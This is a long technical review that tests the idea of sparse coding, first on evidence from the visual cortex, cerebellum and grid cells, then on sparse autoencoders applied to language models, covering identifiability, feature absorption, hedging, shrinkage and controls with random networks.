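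In the anaesthesia test, the researchers showed three adult rats a film of a walk through a forest, while the rats were awake and at four depths of isoflurane anaesthesia. All three measures rose with the dose. To check that visual signals still reached the cortex, the researchers flashed the whole screen 3.75 times a second. The response weakened under anaesthesia, but so did the background activity, and the ratio between them did not fall significantly.

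Berkes and colleagues concluded that V1 does not actively optimise sparseness, and that the high values in earlier studies were probably a side effect of cells being selective, or of anaesthesia. Their ferret data are unlikely to be noise, because three measures agree. But each electrode picked up several cells, so the sparseness values are lower bounds. They argued that this doesn't affect comparisons between conditions, which is true only if the number of cells per electrode and the similarity between those cells stay roughly constant as the animal grows.

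The anaesthesia result is harder to interpret. Losing background firing raises S on its own, as in the example with 10, 0, 0 and 0. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share of cells below threshold also rose, and Berkes and colleagues chose that measure partly because it is insensitive to such shifts. But anaesthetics of this kind also strengthen inhibition in the cortex, which could make activity sparser for reasons unrelated to how the awake cortex represents images.

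### A sparse coding model that grows less sparse

Zylberberg and DeWeese replied that sparse coding models can also become less sparse as they learn, depending on their starting state. Their model, SAILnet, has 250 spiking units that inhibit one another, and each unit adjusts its firing threshold to keep its long-run firing rate near a target. The target and the other settings determine how sparse the network ends up, but the modeller chooses the starting state separately. A network that started with high thresholds and strong inhibition became less sparse as it learned, while one that started with low thresholds and weak inhibition became sparser. Both ended with similar sparseness and similar receptive fields.

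The starting state is therefore a better test of sparse coding than the direction of change. Zylberberg and DeWeese's explanation fits the ferret results only if, at eye-opening, the cortex responds to images more sparsely than its mature circuits would. Researchers could look for the high thresholds or strong inhibition that would cause this. The model also implies that if an experimenter made an adult cortex unusually active or unusually quiet, it should gradually return to its usual level. That would still not establish sparse coding, because a cortex that only regulates its firing rates might do the same.

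The growing dependence between the ferrets' cells is harder to reconcile with SAILnet, whose inhibitory connections learn to make its units less correlated. Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledged that this finding conflicts with the usual argument that efficient codes reduce redundancy, and that the difference between awake and anaesthetised V1 may also be a challenge. Berkes and colleagues suggested that the dependence arises because the mature cortex combines input from the eye with expectations from higher areas to work out what an ambiguous edge belongs to. Zylberberg and DeWeese replied that such models had not yet explained the shapes of simple-cell receptive fields, which sparse coding does explain.

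### What experience changes

Spontaneous activity in the visual cortex of young mice becomes sparser after their eyes open. Rochefort, Garaschuk and colleagues (2009), in *Sparsification of neuronal activity in the visual cortex at eye-opening*, imaged the slow waves that pass through this area without any stimulus. More than 75% of cells took part in each wave before the eyes opened, 36% one day after, and 12% in adulthood.

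Rochefort and colleagues also raised mice in the dark. The change from dense to sparse waves still happened, but three to four days later than usual. Visual experience therefore affects the timing, but the sparsification depends mainly on processes inside the growing brain and can't result from learning a sparse code for natural scenes. *Developmental Emergence of Sparse Coding* reproduces the change in a model of the maturing circuit, in which the cortex needs increasingly strong input to set off a large burst of activity. Zylberberg and DeWeese doubted that these data bear on the ferret dispute, since sparse coding theory makes few predictions about activity without a stimulus.

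Responses to natural films in mice show more clearly which features develop without vision and which depend on it. *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes* tested V1 cells with a film in the receptive field and either a natural or a phase-scrambled film around it. In mice raised in the dark, the natural surround suppressed firing by about 61% and the scrambled one by about 52%, and both made cells more selective. The difference between the two effects was not significant, whereas normally reared mice become increasingly sensitive to the structure of natural surrounds as they mature. The mechanism that makes responses sparse thus develops without vision, and visual experience tunes it to natural scenes. If this holds in other species, a change in overall sparseness is a poor measure of the effect of learning.

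Adult cortex can also become sparser with exposure alone. Homann and colleagues showed four awake mice a loop of four artificial images for about an hour a day over six days, with no task or reward. Across the roughly 50 cells they followed in each mouse, population sparseness was about 0.82 overall and rose significantly over the six days. The most responsive tenth of the cells were about 40 to 55 times as active as the least responsive half, and this ratio also rose. The strongest cells kept roughly the same responses, while the responses of weaker cells declined. Strongly responding cells also lost some of their responses to images other than the one they responded to most.

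Homann and colleagues interpret this as a gain in efficiency. They cite evidence from anaesthetised mice, in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, that a small share of highly active V1 cells carries most of the information about natural images. Other researchers had interpreted similar declines as a reduced representation of a familiar stimulus. The two interpretations are hard to distinguish with only four images, each shown thousands of times a day. The effect must also level off, because S would pass its maximum of 1 by day 25 if it kept rising at the same rate.

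Sparsity also depends on what the animal is doing. In *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, cells in the upper layers responded to fewer stimuli when the animal moved its own eyes to a new spot than when an image appeared. Vinje and Gallant had found that responses were slightly sparser during free viewing than during films that recreated it. These results in awake animals fit Berkes and colleagues' expectation that an optimised cortex would be sparsest in its normal working state, but the comparison with anaesthesia does not.

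### Whether sparse cells are easier to interpret

The claim that sparseness makes cells interpretable has the least direct support. Tolhurst and colleagues found that differences in how ferret cells responded to moving gratings accounted for 67% of the variation in the cells' sparseness. We would expect this if cells are sparse because they are tuned to particular features, but it gives no reason to think that making a cell fire less would make its tuning easier to describe.

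Sparseness can also make a cell look simpler than it is. The best-known sparse cells in the human brain respond to different pictures of one famous person and even to that person's written name. *The Value of Failure in Science* recounts how these "Jennifer Aniston cells" revived the old idea of grandmother cells, each devoted to one person or thing, though one of their discoverers, Quian Quiroga, does not believe they are grandmother cells as originally conceived. Suppose a cell responds to a random 1 in 200 of the things a person knows, and an experimenter tests it with 100 of them. If the cell responds to anything in the test, there is a 77% chance that it responds to exactly one item, and the experimenter will be tempted to name the cell after it. But if the person knows 20,000 things, the cell responds to about 100 of them, so it is polysemantic, as many artificial neurons are.

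Some sparse cells have no simple label. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (2023) notes that a smell activates a small and apparently random subset of a fruit fly's Kenyon cells, which the fly uses to learn about odours. Other cells have a simple description but are not sparse. *Dual-feature selectivity* describes visual neurons in macaques and mice that one kind of feature excites and another suppresses. These neurons are often active and use their whole range of firing rates, yet two features largely describe each one.

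Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, argued that neuroscientists had come to see only the benefits of sparse codes. They were most concerned that sparse codes could limit generalisation. If similar situations activate separate sets of cells, what an animal learns in one does not carry over to the next. They also argued that other properties of neural circuits, such as silent synapses and inhibitory cells, could provide the fast learning and large memory that others attributed to sparseness.

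Much of this dispute concerns the cerebellum, where classical theory held that the numerous granule cells turn their input into a sparse code so that later cells can tell similar patterns apart. According to the review *Prediction signals in the cerebellum*, recent recordings have found dense and redundant granule-cell activity during several behaviours. Jörntell's own group found little sign of sparse coding in cats, though *Spatiotemporal network coding of physiological mossy fiber inputs* notes that studies in mice have found the mixing of inputs that sparse coding would need. *Task-dependent optimal representations* could reconcile such findings with a model in which the best share of active cells depends on what the animal has to learn. That share is higher for smooth control of movement than for sorting complex stimuli into categories.

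Some brain areas seem to benefit from cells that are hard to label. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. Many cells responded to combinations of object, position in the sequence and type of task, and their responses were not just the sum of separate effects.

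A small example shows why this helps. Suppose cell a is active when a light is red, cell b is active when rule B applies, and a later cell should fire when exactly one of these is true. If the later cell can only compare a weighted sum of a and b with a threshold, no weights will work, because two inputs that are each strong enough to make it fire alone will also make it fire together. Adding a mixed cell m, which is active only when a and b both are, solves the problem, because a + b − 2m exceeds 0.5 when exactly one of a and b is active, and not otherwise. In the monkeys, a simple readout could make fewer such distinctions on trials where the animal made an error, which suggests that the mixed responses matter for behaviour.

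Mixed selectivity is compatible with sparse activity. If the four combinations of light and rule are equally common, m is active a quarter of the time, while a and b are each active half the time, so m is the sparsest of the three even though its label is less convenient.

### Grid cells and the modeller's choices

Neuroscientists have had a related argument over grid cells, which fire whenever an animal crosses any of a set of points arranged in a triangular lattice. Several groups trained artificial networks to track their position from their own speed and direction, found units with similar lattices, and took this as evidence that grid cells exist because the brain has to track position. This reasoning infers what the brain optimises from a resemblance between its cells and a trained model, as does the reasoning that V1 uses sparse coding because sparse coding models learn similar edge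 filters.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 such networks with varied designs and settings. Most learned the task, but only about a tenth of those developed grid-like units. The result depended most on what the networks were trained to output. Grid-like units appeared when the networks were trained to predict the activity of simulated place cells, which fire at one location, and the modeller gave those cells a suppressive surround of a suitable width. Networks trained to output their coordinates did not develop grid-like units.

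Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* that their earlier theory had already predicted which networks would form lattices and which would not. In the theory, place cells with a suppressive surround favour wave-like patterns of one wavelength. Waves running in any direction meet the objective equally well, and so do many mixtures of them. Requiring firing rates to be non-negative favours three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a triangular lattice. In the terms used for sparse coding, the constraint *selects* the lattice from otherwise equally good solutions.

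Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the theory describes trained networks only loosely. They also argued that the reply had indirectly confirmed their point, because the lattices came from choices unrelated to tracking position. Both sides' results imply that training a network to track position is not enough to produce grid cells. The two sides disagree over whether the extra conditions are facts about the brain that a good model should include, or settings that modellers adjusted until grids appeared. Recordings from real place cells would be more direct evidence on this than further training runs, since they could show whether those cells have the suppressive surround that the lattices depend on.

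## When a sparsity penalty finds the true components and when it distorts them

Nobody knows the true components of a brain's activity or a language model's, so researchers create artificial data from components they choose and check whether a sparsity penalty recovers them. Identifiability theorems also give conditions under which only one answer fits the data.

### Which axes the penalty selects

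When exactly one of two sources is active on each input, turning the axes by 45 degrees raises the L1 penalty from 1 to about 1.41, as in the earlier example of rotated codes. At an angle θ the penalty is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which rises as θ goes from 0 to 45 degrees and then falls until 90 degrees, where the two axes have swapped places. An optimiser can therefore descend to the right axes from almost any starting angle.

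For two independent Gaussian sources with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected penalty is 2√(2/π), or about 1.60, at every angle. An optimiser run on a finite sample will still return a "best" pair of axes, because chance makes the penalty slightly lower at one angle than at the rest. With 1,000 samples, the average penalties at 0 and 45 degrees typically differ by about 0.01, compared with 0.41 for the sparse sources. A second run on the same sample may well return the same axes, so fresh data is needed to show that they are due to chance.

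The penalty can also have a sharp minimum at the wrong axes. Suppose there are two independent sources, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. In the true axes, every input has an L1 penalty of 2. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, every input lies on one of them, 1.41 from the origin, and has a penalty of 1.41. The penalty therefore selects the turned axes on every fresh sample, even though the two sources are real and independent. L1 reliably finds sources only if they are themselves sparse.

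Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no unsupervised method can recover independent sources without assumptions about both the model and the data. The thesis *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) sketches why. There is always a second set of sources that would generate the same data, and changing any one source in the first set changes every source in the second. One way to build the second set is to stretch each source until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate the stretched sources, and then undo the stretching. The rotation can't be detected from the data, for the same reason as in the Gaussian example.

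This construction doesn't apply directly to SAEs, because the stretching is nonlinear and an SAE has to rebuild activations as a weighted sum of fixed directions. Under that restriction, sparse sources can be recovered if the activations really are sparse sums, but a good fit doesn't establish that they are. In experiments, Locatello and colleagues found that each method produced the properties its loss rewarded, but they needed labels to identify which models had separated the true sources.

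### When only one sparse code fits

Suppose a researcher already knows the directions and only needs the code. Let A and B be orthogonal unit directions, and let M = (A + B)/√2 be the unit direction halfway between them. The input 2A + B is also equal to A + √2M. Both codes are exact and use two units, so a limit of two active units doesn't determine which one to choose. An L1 penalty favours the code with M, because its coefficients sum to about 2.41 instead of 3. It does so whether or not M corresponds to anything in the process that produced the data.

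The risk of such ties depends on the dictionary's spark, which *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) defines as the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If two different codes rebuild the same input, their difference rebuilds zero, so it must have at least as many nonzero entries as the spark. But two codes with k nonzero entries each can differ in at most 2k places, so if k is less than half the spark, only one such code can rebuild the input. The spark of A, B and M is 3, so this guarantees a unique code only for inputs that need a single unit.

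Spark is impractical to compute for a large dictionary. Donoho and Elad (2003) proved a version that is easier to check, based on the coherence μ, which is the largest absolute dot product between two different unit directions. In the form given by *Sparse Approximation, List Decoding, and Uncertainty Principles* (2014), a code with k nonzero entries is the unique sparsest one if

k < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

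*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives a stricter condition, μ < 1/(3k), under which minimising L1 also finds that code.

These guarantees don't cover the SAEs that people use. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a small language model, Pythia-160M, with 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions and 40 active units per token. The coherence of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions can't fall below about 0.033, so the theorem covers at most 15 active units. With random directions, the coherence is about 0.2 and the theorem covers two or three. The spark condition would allow 384 active units with random directions, since any 768 of them are almost certainly independent. But it assumes exact reconstruction. An SAE always leaves some error, and then sets of directions that are only nearly dependent cause ambiguity too.

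### When the tool must also learn the directions

An SAE has to learn its directions and its codes together. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) review several guarantees for this harder problem. Spielman and colleagues (2012) gave efficient algorithms that exactly recover dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions. Wu and Yu (2018) proved local identifiability for dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, when the number of active directions is at most on the order of 1/μ². Local identifiability means that no nearby dictionary does as well, but it doesn't guarantee that an optimiser will find the right one. Like the uniqueness theorems, these results assume that the data are sparse sums of fixed directions.

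Nelson and colleagues proved that even a perfectly stable dictionary need not fix the codes. For some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the data equally well while activating different units. They also proved a positive result for SAEs with low reconstruction error. Two such SAEs will have nearly the same directions and codes, apart from order and sign, if every vector z that uses only the units active on some pair of inputs satisfies

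(1 − δ) ‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖z‖²

where D is the dictionary and δ is small. This means that directions which have to be told apart are close to orthogonal. Unlike the classical version, which covers every possible combination of directions, a researcher can estimate this condition from data.

The theorem also requires that, for each feature, some pairs of inputs share that feature and no other. It therefore doesn't cover hierarchies of features, which are common in language. For example, if one feature represents the word "short" and another represents words that start with S, any two inputs that share the first feature also share the second.

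Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data made from exact sparse sums, and separate runs produced almost identical SAEs once the encoder had several steps to compute each code. On Pythia-160M, the same change lowered the reconstruction error but made SAEs from separate runs less similar. They attribute this drop in similarity to the optimisation, but another possibility is that the activations aren't sparse sums of 4,096 directions.

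Minimizing reconstruction error alone does not reliably recover the true features, even when they exist. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an SAE with more units than there are features can reach zero error, in a simplified version of the loss, without recovering any of them. Training can also get stuck. In one of their examples, an SAE has two features to learn and two units, only one of which can be active at a time. If one unit responds to both features and reconstructs each as their average, while the other unit never activates, no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the error.

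Tang and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,000 units on a test set built from 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, each active on about 1% of inputs. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest activations, closely matched 85% of the features. An SAE with the standard L1 penalty closely matched none. Its best match for each feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.21, compared with about 0.15 for 16,000 random directions. The L1 penalty probably doesn't fully explain this failure, because L1 SAEs have recovered independent features perfectly in smaller tests. The training settings may matter as much as the design.

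Theorists have also asked why a network's activations would be sparse sums. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) studied networks trained to classify inputs generated by hidden variables. If the correct label probabilities depend on n′ independent linear combinations of these variables, and the network's representation has at least n′ dimensions, then at the optimum the part of the representation that affects the output is a linear mixture of the hidden variables. If at most k variables are also active at once and the spark of the mixture exceeds 2k, sparse coding can separate the variables. Klindt and colleagues had argued for the same two steps, training followed by sparse coding, in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025).

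The simulations in Zhou and Klindt show that a method can fall well short of the right answer even when that answer is unique. With supervision, sparse inference recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly at every sparsity level. Unsupervised dictionary learning, which is closer to what an SAE does, reached an average correlation of 0.86 with the true variables when only one was active at a time, and did notably worse as more became active. The theory also requires at least n′ dimensions. With fewer, the best representation is generally nonlinear and the guarantee fails. A language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens using a few thousand dimensions may well have too few.

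Zhou and Klindt also found that units can learn to encode single features without a sparsity penalty. This requires non-negative activations, as many units as hidden variables, a fixed variance for the activations, and a penalty on their squared size. For example, if two hidden variables are independent and exponentially distributed, each with mean 1 and variance 1, a unit that copies one of them has an average squared activation of 2. A unit that adds them and divides by √2 has the same variance, but its mean is 1.41 and its average squared activation is 3. Mixing variables therefore incurs a larger penalty, so at the optimum each unit encodes one variable. The proof assumes that the hidden variables are also non-negative, and the result degrades substantially when they are not.

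Zhou and Klindt say the largest gap in their theory is whether a true sparse process exists, and they suggest that no amount of data may settle the question.

### Absorption, splitting and shrinkage

Even when true sparse features exist, the sparsity penalty can favour a false description of them. Suppose again that A and B are orthogonal, unit-length features and B never occurs without A. One SAE has a unit for A and a unit for B. Another replaces the unit for B with one for M, the direction halfway between A and B, and switches off the unit for A whenever B is present.

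| Input | Code with units for A and B | Code with units for A and M |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | (1, 0), L1 = 1 | (1, 0), L1 = 1 |
| A and B together | (1, 1), L1 = 2 | (0, 1.41), L1 = 1.41 |

Both SAEs rebuild every input exactly, so even a tiny penalty favours the second one. Its first unit looks like a detector for A but fails whenever B is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption. In their proof the cost of a joint input falls from 2 to 1, because they allow the merged direction to be longer than 1. The average cost is

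p(2 − δ) + q

where p is the probability that A and B occur together, q is the probability that A occurs alone, and δ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. The cost falls steadily as δ rises, so gradient descent has a downhill path the whole way. Limiting the number of active units doesn't help, because absorption also reduces that number from two to one.

Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. When A was present in 95% of the inputs containing B, the unit for A had an activation of 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs containing both.

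The best example from a real model comes from an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B. One unit seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". A separate "short" unit activated instead, and its direction contained a small component of "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues had located the "starts with S" direction independently, using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. Switching off the "short" unit sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the probe's direction from that unit, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses a common "starts with S" direction for "short" too, and that the exception exists only in the SAE. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

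Tang and colleagues instead explain absorption as one of the poor solutions in which training can get stuck. Both explanations can be true. Better optimisation would reduce absorption where training is stuck, but increase it where absorption lowers the loss.

A related effect is feature splitting, where one unit of a small SAE becomes several more specific units in a larger one. For example, a unit for "mathematics" might become separate units for algebra and geometry. Suppose feature A always occurs with either B₁ or B₂, which are orthogonal to A and never occur together. The sparsity penalty is 2 on every input if each feature has its own unit, but 1.41 if one unit represents A with B₁ and another represents A with B₂. The second arrangement has no unit for the general feature, A. Splitting can be harmless, as when another Gemma SAE used separate units for tokens starting with "L" and "l",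 because a researcher can still recognise both. But the number of features an SAE finds then depends partly on how many units the researcher gave it.

The L1 penalty also distorts the strength of features that the SAE has identified correctly. If a feature has true strength a, the non-negative activation z that minimises (a − z)² + λz is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a strength of 10 becomes 9.5, a strength of 1 becomes 0.5, and a strength of 0.4 becomes zero, so weaker features lose a larger share of their strength. A TopK SAE avoids this because it does not penalise the size of activations.

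Overlap between feature directions causes a different kind of shrinkage, which weakened the readings of the three features 120 degrees apart. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can fully recover the true features, without shrinking or losing any, when they are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. That condition is much stricter than ordinary sparsity, and a model that activates dozens of features per token doesn't meet it.

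### Too few units, or too few active at once

Absorption is less common in a narrow SAE, but a narrow SAE can mix features that occur together into one unit. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies SAEs with fewer units than features. Suppose feature A occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with feature B on 10%, and the SAE has only one unit, which uses the same direction to encode and decode. If the unit points exactly along A, it reconstructs none of B, and the average squared error is 0.10. If it turns about 17 degrees towards B, the error falls to 0.07, because the turn adds a small error on each input that contains only A but removes a larger one on each input that contains both.

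The reconstruction error causes this mixing, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging, and more sparsity pressure does not reliably prevent it. In the example above, B occurs only when the unit is already active, so mixing some of B into the unit does not raise L0. When two features merely tended to occur together, a strong enough L1 penalty removed the mixing. But when they tended to avoid each other, the unit for one feature acquired a negative component of the other, and raising the penalty had no effect.

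Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in real models by adding 64 units to trained SAEs and continuing training. If the old units had been representing parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once new units take over those features. The old units changed in the expected directions. The effect was strongest in SAEs with 4,096 units or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536 units, the largest size tested. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but worsens absorption, so no width removes both.

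Hedging can also occur when an SAE has enough units but is allowed too few active units per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from 50 orthogonal features, with an average of 11 active per input. An SAE limited to an average of 11 active units recovered the features exactly. An SAE limited to 5 mixed correlated features in every unit, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE they built by hand from the true features and held to the same limit. An SAE limited to 18 also mixed features but still got many of them right.

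Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that if the limit is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. They demonstrated this with five features, with an average of two active at a time. An SAE that started at the correct dictionary with a limit of 1.8 drifted to a solution that mixed the features. In the larger test, SAEs whose limit rose gradually from 2 to 11 never fully recovered, while those that began at 20 did.

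This undermines a common way of judging SAEs. Developers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lowest error at a given sparsity. At low L0, they would therefore reject an SAE that had found exactly the right features.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the average overlap between an SAE's directions, which was lowest at the correct L0 in their artificial data. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near that value also did best on a separate test, in which a classifier recognised labelled concepts from a few units. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including the one that did not activate on "short" (L0 of 59).

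The agreement with the labelled test makes the estimate more credible, since low overlap alone only indicates that the directions are nearly orthogonal, and a model's features might not be. But the estimate is still rough, because for one Gemma layer the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. At an L0 of 750, some units seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests that no single value suits every feature. It is easier to rule out very sparse SAEs from this evidence than to identify the right one.

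### What shape of feature an SAE can find

The arguments so far depend on each feature being a direction. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every SAE design also builds in an assumption about how features are arranged around those directions. A unit in a standard SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a feature only if a flat boundary separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it. A TopK unit is active when its reading is among the k largest, which works for features that differ in angle. TopK also uses the same number of units for every input, although some features may need one dimension and others several.

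Both designs have trouble with features whose meaning depends on strength. Suppose a direction in a model means one thing at strengths between 1 and 2 and another at strengths above 2. A standard unit that is active at 1.5 is also active at 3, so no single unit can be active only in the lower range. In a TopK SAE, ignoring offsets, doubling the input doubles every activation and leaves the same units active. Hewitt's vector steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, which suggests that real models contain such features.

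Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial data and on real model activations, and found that SAEs missed features that violated their assumptions. They then designed an SAE that allows curved boundaries and features that differ in dimension, and it recovered features that the other SAEs missed. They conclude that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all".

Ordinary SAEs allow only positive activations, which is another such assumption. Nelson and colleagues tested it on artificial data with both positive and negative codes. Allowing negative activations cut a TopK SAE's reconstruction error on this data from 0.447 to 0.318, but on Pythia-160M it raised the error slightly, from 0.166 to 0.177. Since the change helped when the data was known to contain negative codes, its failure to help on Pythia-160M is weak evidence that most features in that model are one-sided.

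A group of units in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a feature that no single unit captures. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes two ways an SAE's dictionary can represent such a shape. It can use a few directions whose combinations contain the whole circle, or a set of landmark points along it.

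Sparsity pressure affects whether an SAE represents the days of the week with two shared axes or with a separate unit for each day. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a code with two signed axes has an average L1 norm of about 1.27, while a code with one unit per day has an L1 norm of 1. The penalty therefore favours seven separate units if the SAE has enough units. Each unit would be easy to label and would respond to only one day, but a researcher who read them one at a time would not learn that the model had arranged the days in a circle.

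## Sparse autoencoders fitted to finished models, and what control experiments show

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by scores and control experiments. Because fitting an SAE doesn't change the model, the SAE must be revealing, selecting or imposing the structure it displays.

### How an SAE works and how researchers score it

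An SAE takes a vector of activations h from one place in a model and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, z holds one activation for each SAE unit, and ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. Each unit therefore has two sets of weights. Its row in W_enc, the encoder, determines which inputs activate it. Its column in W_dec, the decoder, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In the original version, training minimises

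‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many tokens. This is Olshausen and Field's cost with an L1 penalty, except that the SAE computes its coefficients in one step instead of searching for the best ones for each input. Developers keep every decoder column at length 1, for the same reason that Olshausen and Field rescaled their basis functions.

A TopK SAE needs no penalty term, because its limit of k active units enforces sparsity directly. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more units than others. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each unit.

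An SAE can have more than 100,000 units, so researchers automate the labelling. They give a language model the passages in which a unit is most active and ask for a short description. They then test whether the description predicts the unit's activity in other text. In a test called detection, a language model has to use the description to pick out the passages that activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model has to judge whether those tokens activate the unit. Researchers often report an AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

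A high score means a short description predicts when the unit is active. It is not evidence that the original model uses the unit.

Bricken and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic fitted SAEs to a small transformer and found units for DNA sequences and legal terms. Templeton and colleagues (2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a frontier model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the main uses of SAEs since then have depended on treating units one at a time, with researchers labeling a single unit, steering the model with it, or switching it off to see what changes.

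### Testing an explanation against an alternative

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. One alternative is that a network with random weights would give the same result. Suppose a researcher applies a method to B random networks, and m of them score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is then

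p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In a larger version of the paper's film-review test, linear probes on every layer of a trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on 100 copies with random weights. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Researchers can also re-initialise only a few layers, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a checkpoint from partway through training. Each method rules out a different way of getting the result by accident.

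Researchers have tested three alternative explanations for SAE results: that the text alone produces the readable units, that any large enough dictionary would score well, and that many different dictionaries fit equally well.

### SAEs fitted to random networks

Bricken and colleagues ran a random-weight control on one-layer transformers, and explanation scores clearly separated the trained network from the random one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that the separation was smaller in larger models.

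They fitted TopK SAEs with k = 32 to the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a version with every weight matrix redrawn from Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix
- a version redrawn in the same way, except for the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and the matching output weights
- the model as it stood before its first training step
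- the trained model with fresh noise in place of the embedding each time a token appears, so that a word has no consistent representation

Explanations of units from the noise-input version did no better than chance, as expected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, fuzzing scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped. Detection scores showed a similar pattern, and SAE reconstruction quality for the random networks was closer to the trained network's than to the noise-input version's. In the 70-million-parameter model, explanation scores for the random networks were lower.

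A measure of how many different tokens activate a unit did distinguish trained networks from random ones. For each unit, Heap and colleagues added up the activation on each token across the unit's top examples, then computed the entropy of these totals. The entropy is zero if the unit responds to a single token and rises as its activation spreads over more of them. It rose from early to late layers in the trained models, but in the random networks it was usually lower and showed no such rise.

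In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one unit responded to the word "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, training simulators or running shoes. A unit in a redrawn network responded to "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Units like these score well because they are easy to describe. A unit in the trained model responded to parts of many different surnames, including Dunham and Jolie, and its description still scored 0.90. Only the trained models had units that responded to many tokens and also had accurate descriptions. Entropy alone would not identify such units, because it was also high for the noise-input version, whose units follow no pattern.

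Heap and colleagues offer two accounts of why random networks produce readable units. The first is that text is already a sparse mixture of features and random layers pass the mixture on. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz + noise, where z is a sparse list of features and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The features in z are unchanged and only their directions differ, so an SAE could still find them. This argument covers a single matrix multiplication, but real networks also have nonlinear steps.

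The second account is that random networks create sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random MLP. The outputs were almost as easy to describe sparsely when the input was Gaussian noise as when it was a sparse mixture. Word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random MLP. Heap and colleagues leave open which account matters more in transformers.

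The control by Heap and colleagues shows that a high average explanation score can't establish that an SAE has found something the model learned. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in untrained ones, and the control does not show this.

### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained model and randomises the SAE. It first tests SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the right number of units and the right L0. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a hierarchical design called Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200.

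In a more realistic version, some features were tens of thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can miss so many features and still reconstruct well partly because, at these frequencies, the most common 8% account for about 55% of all feature activity.

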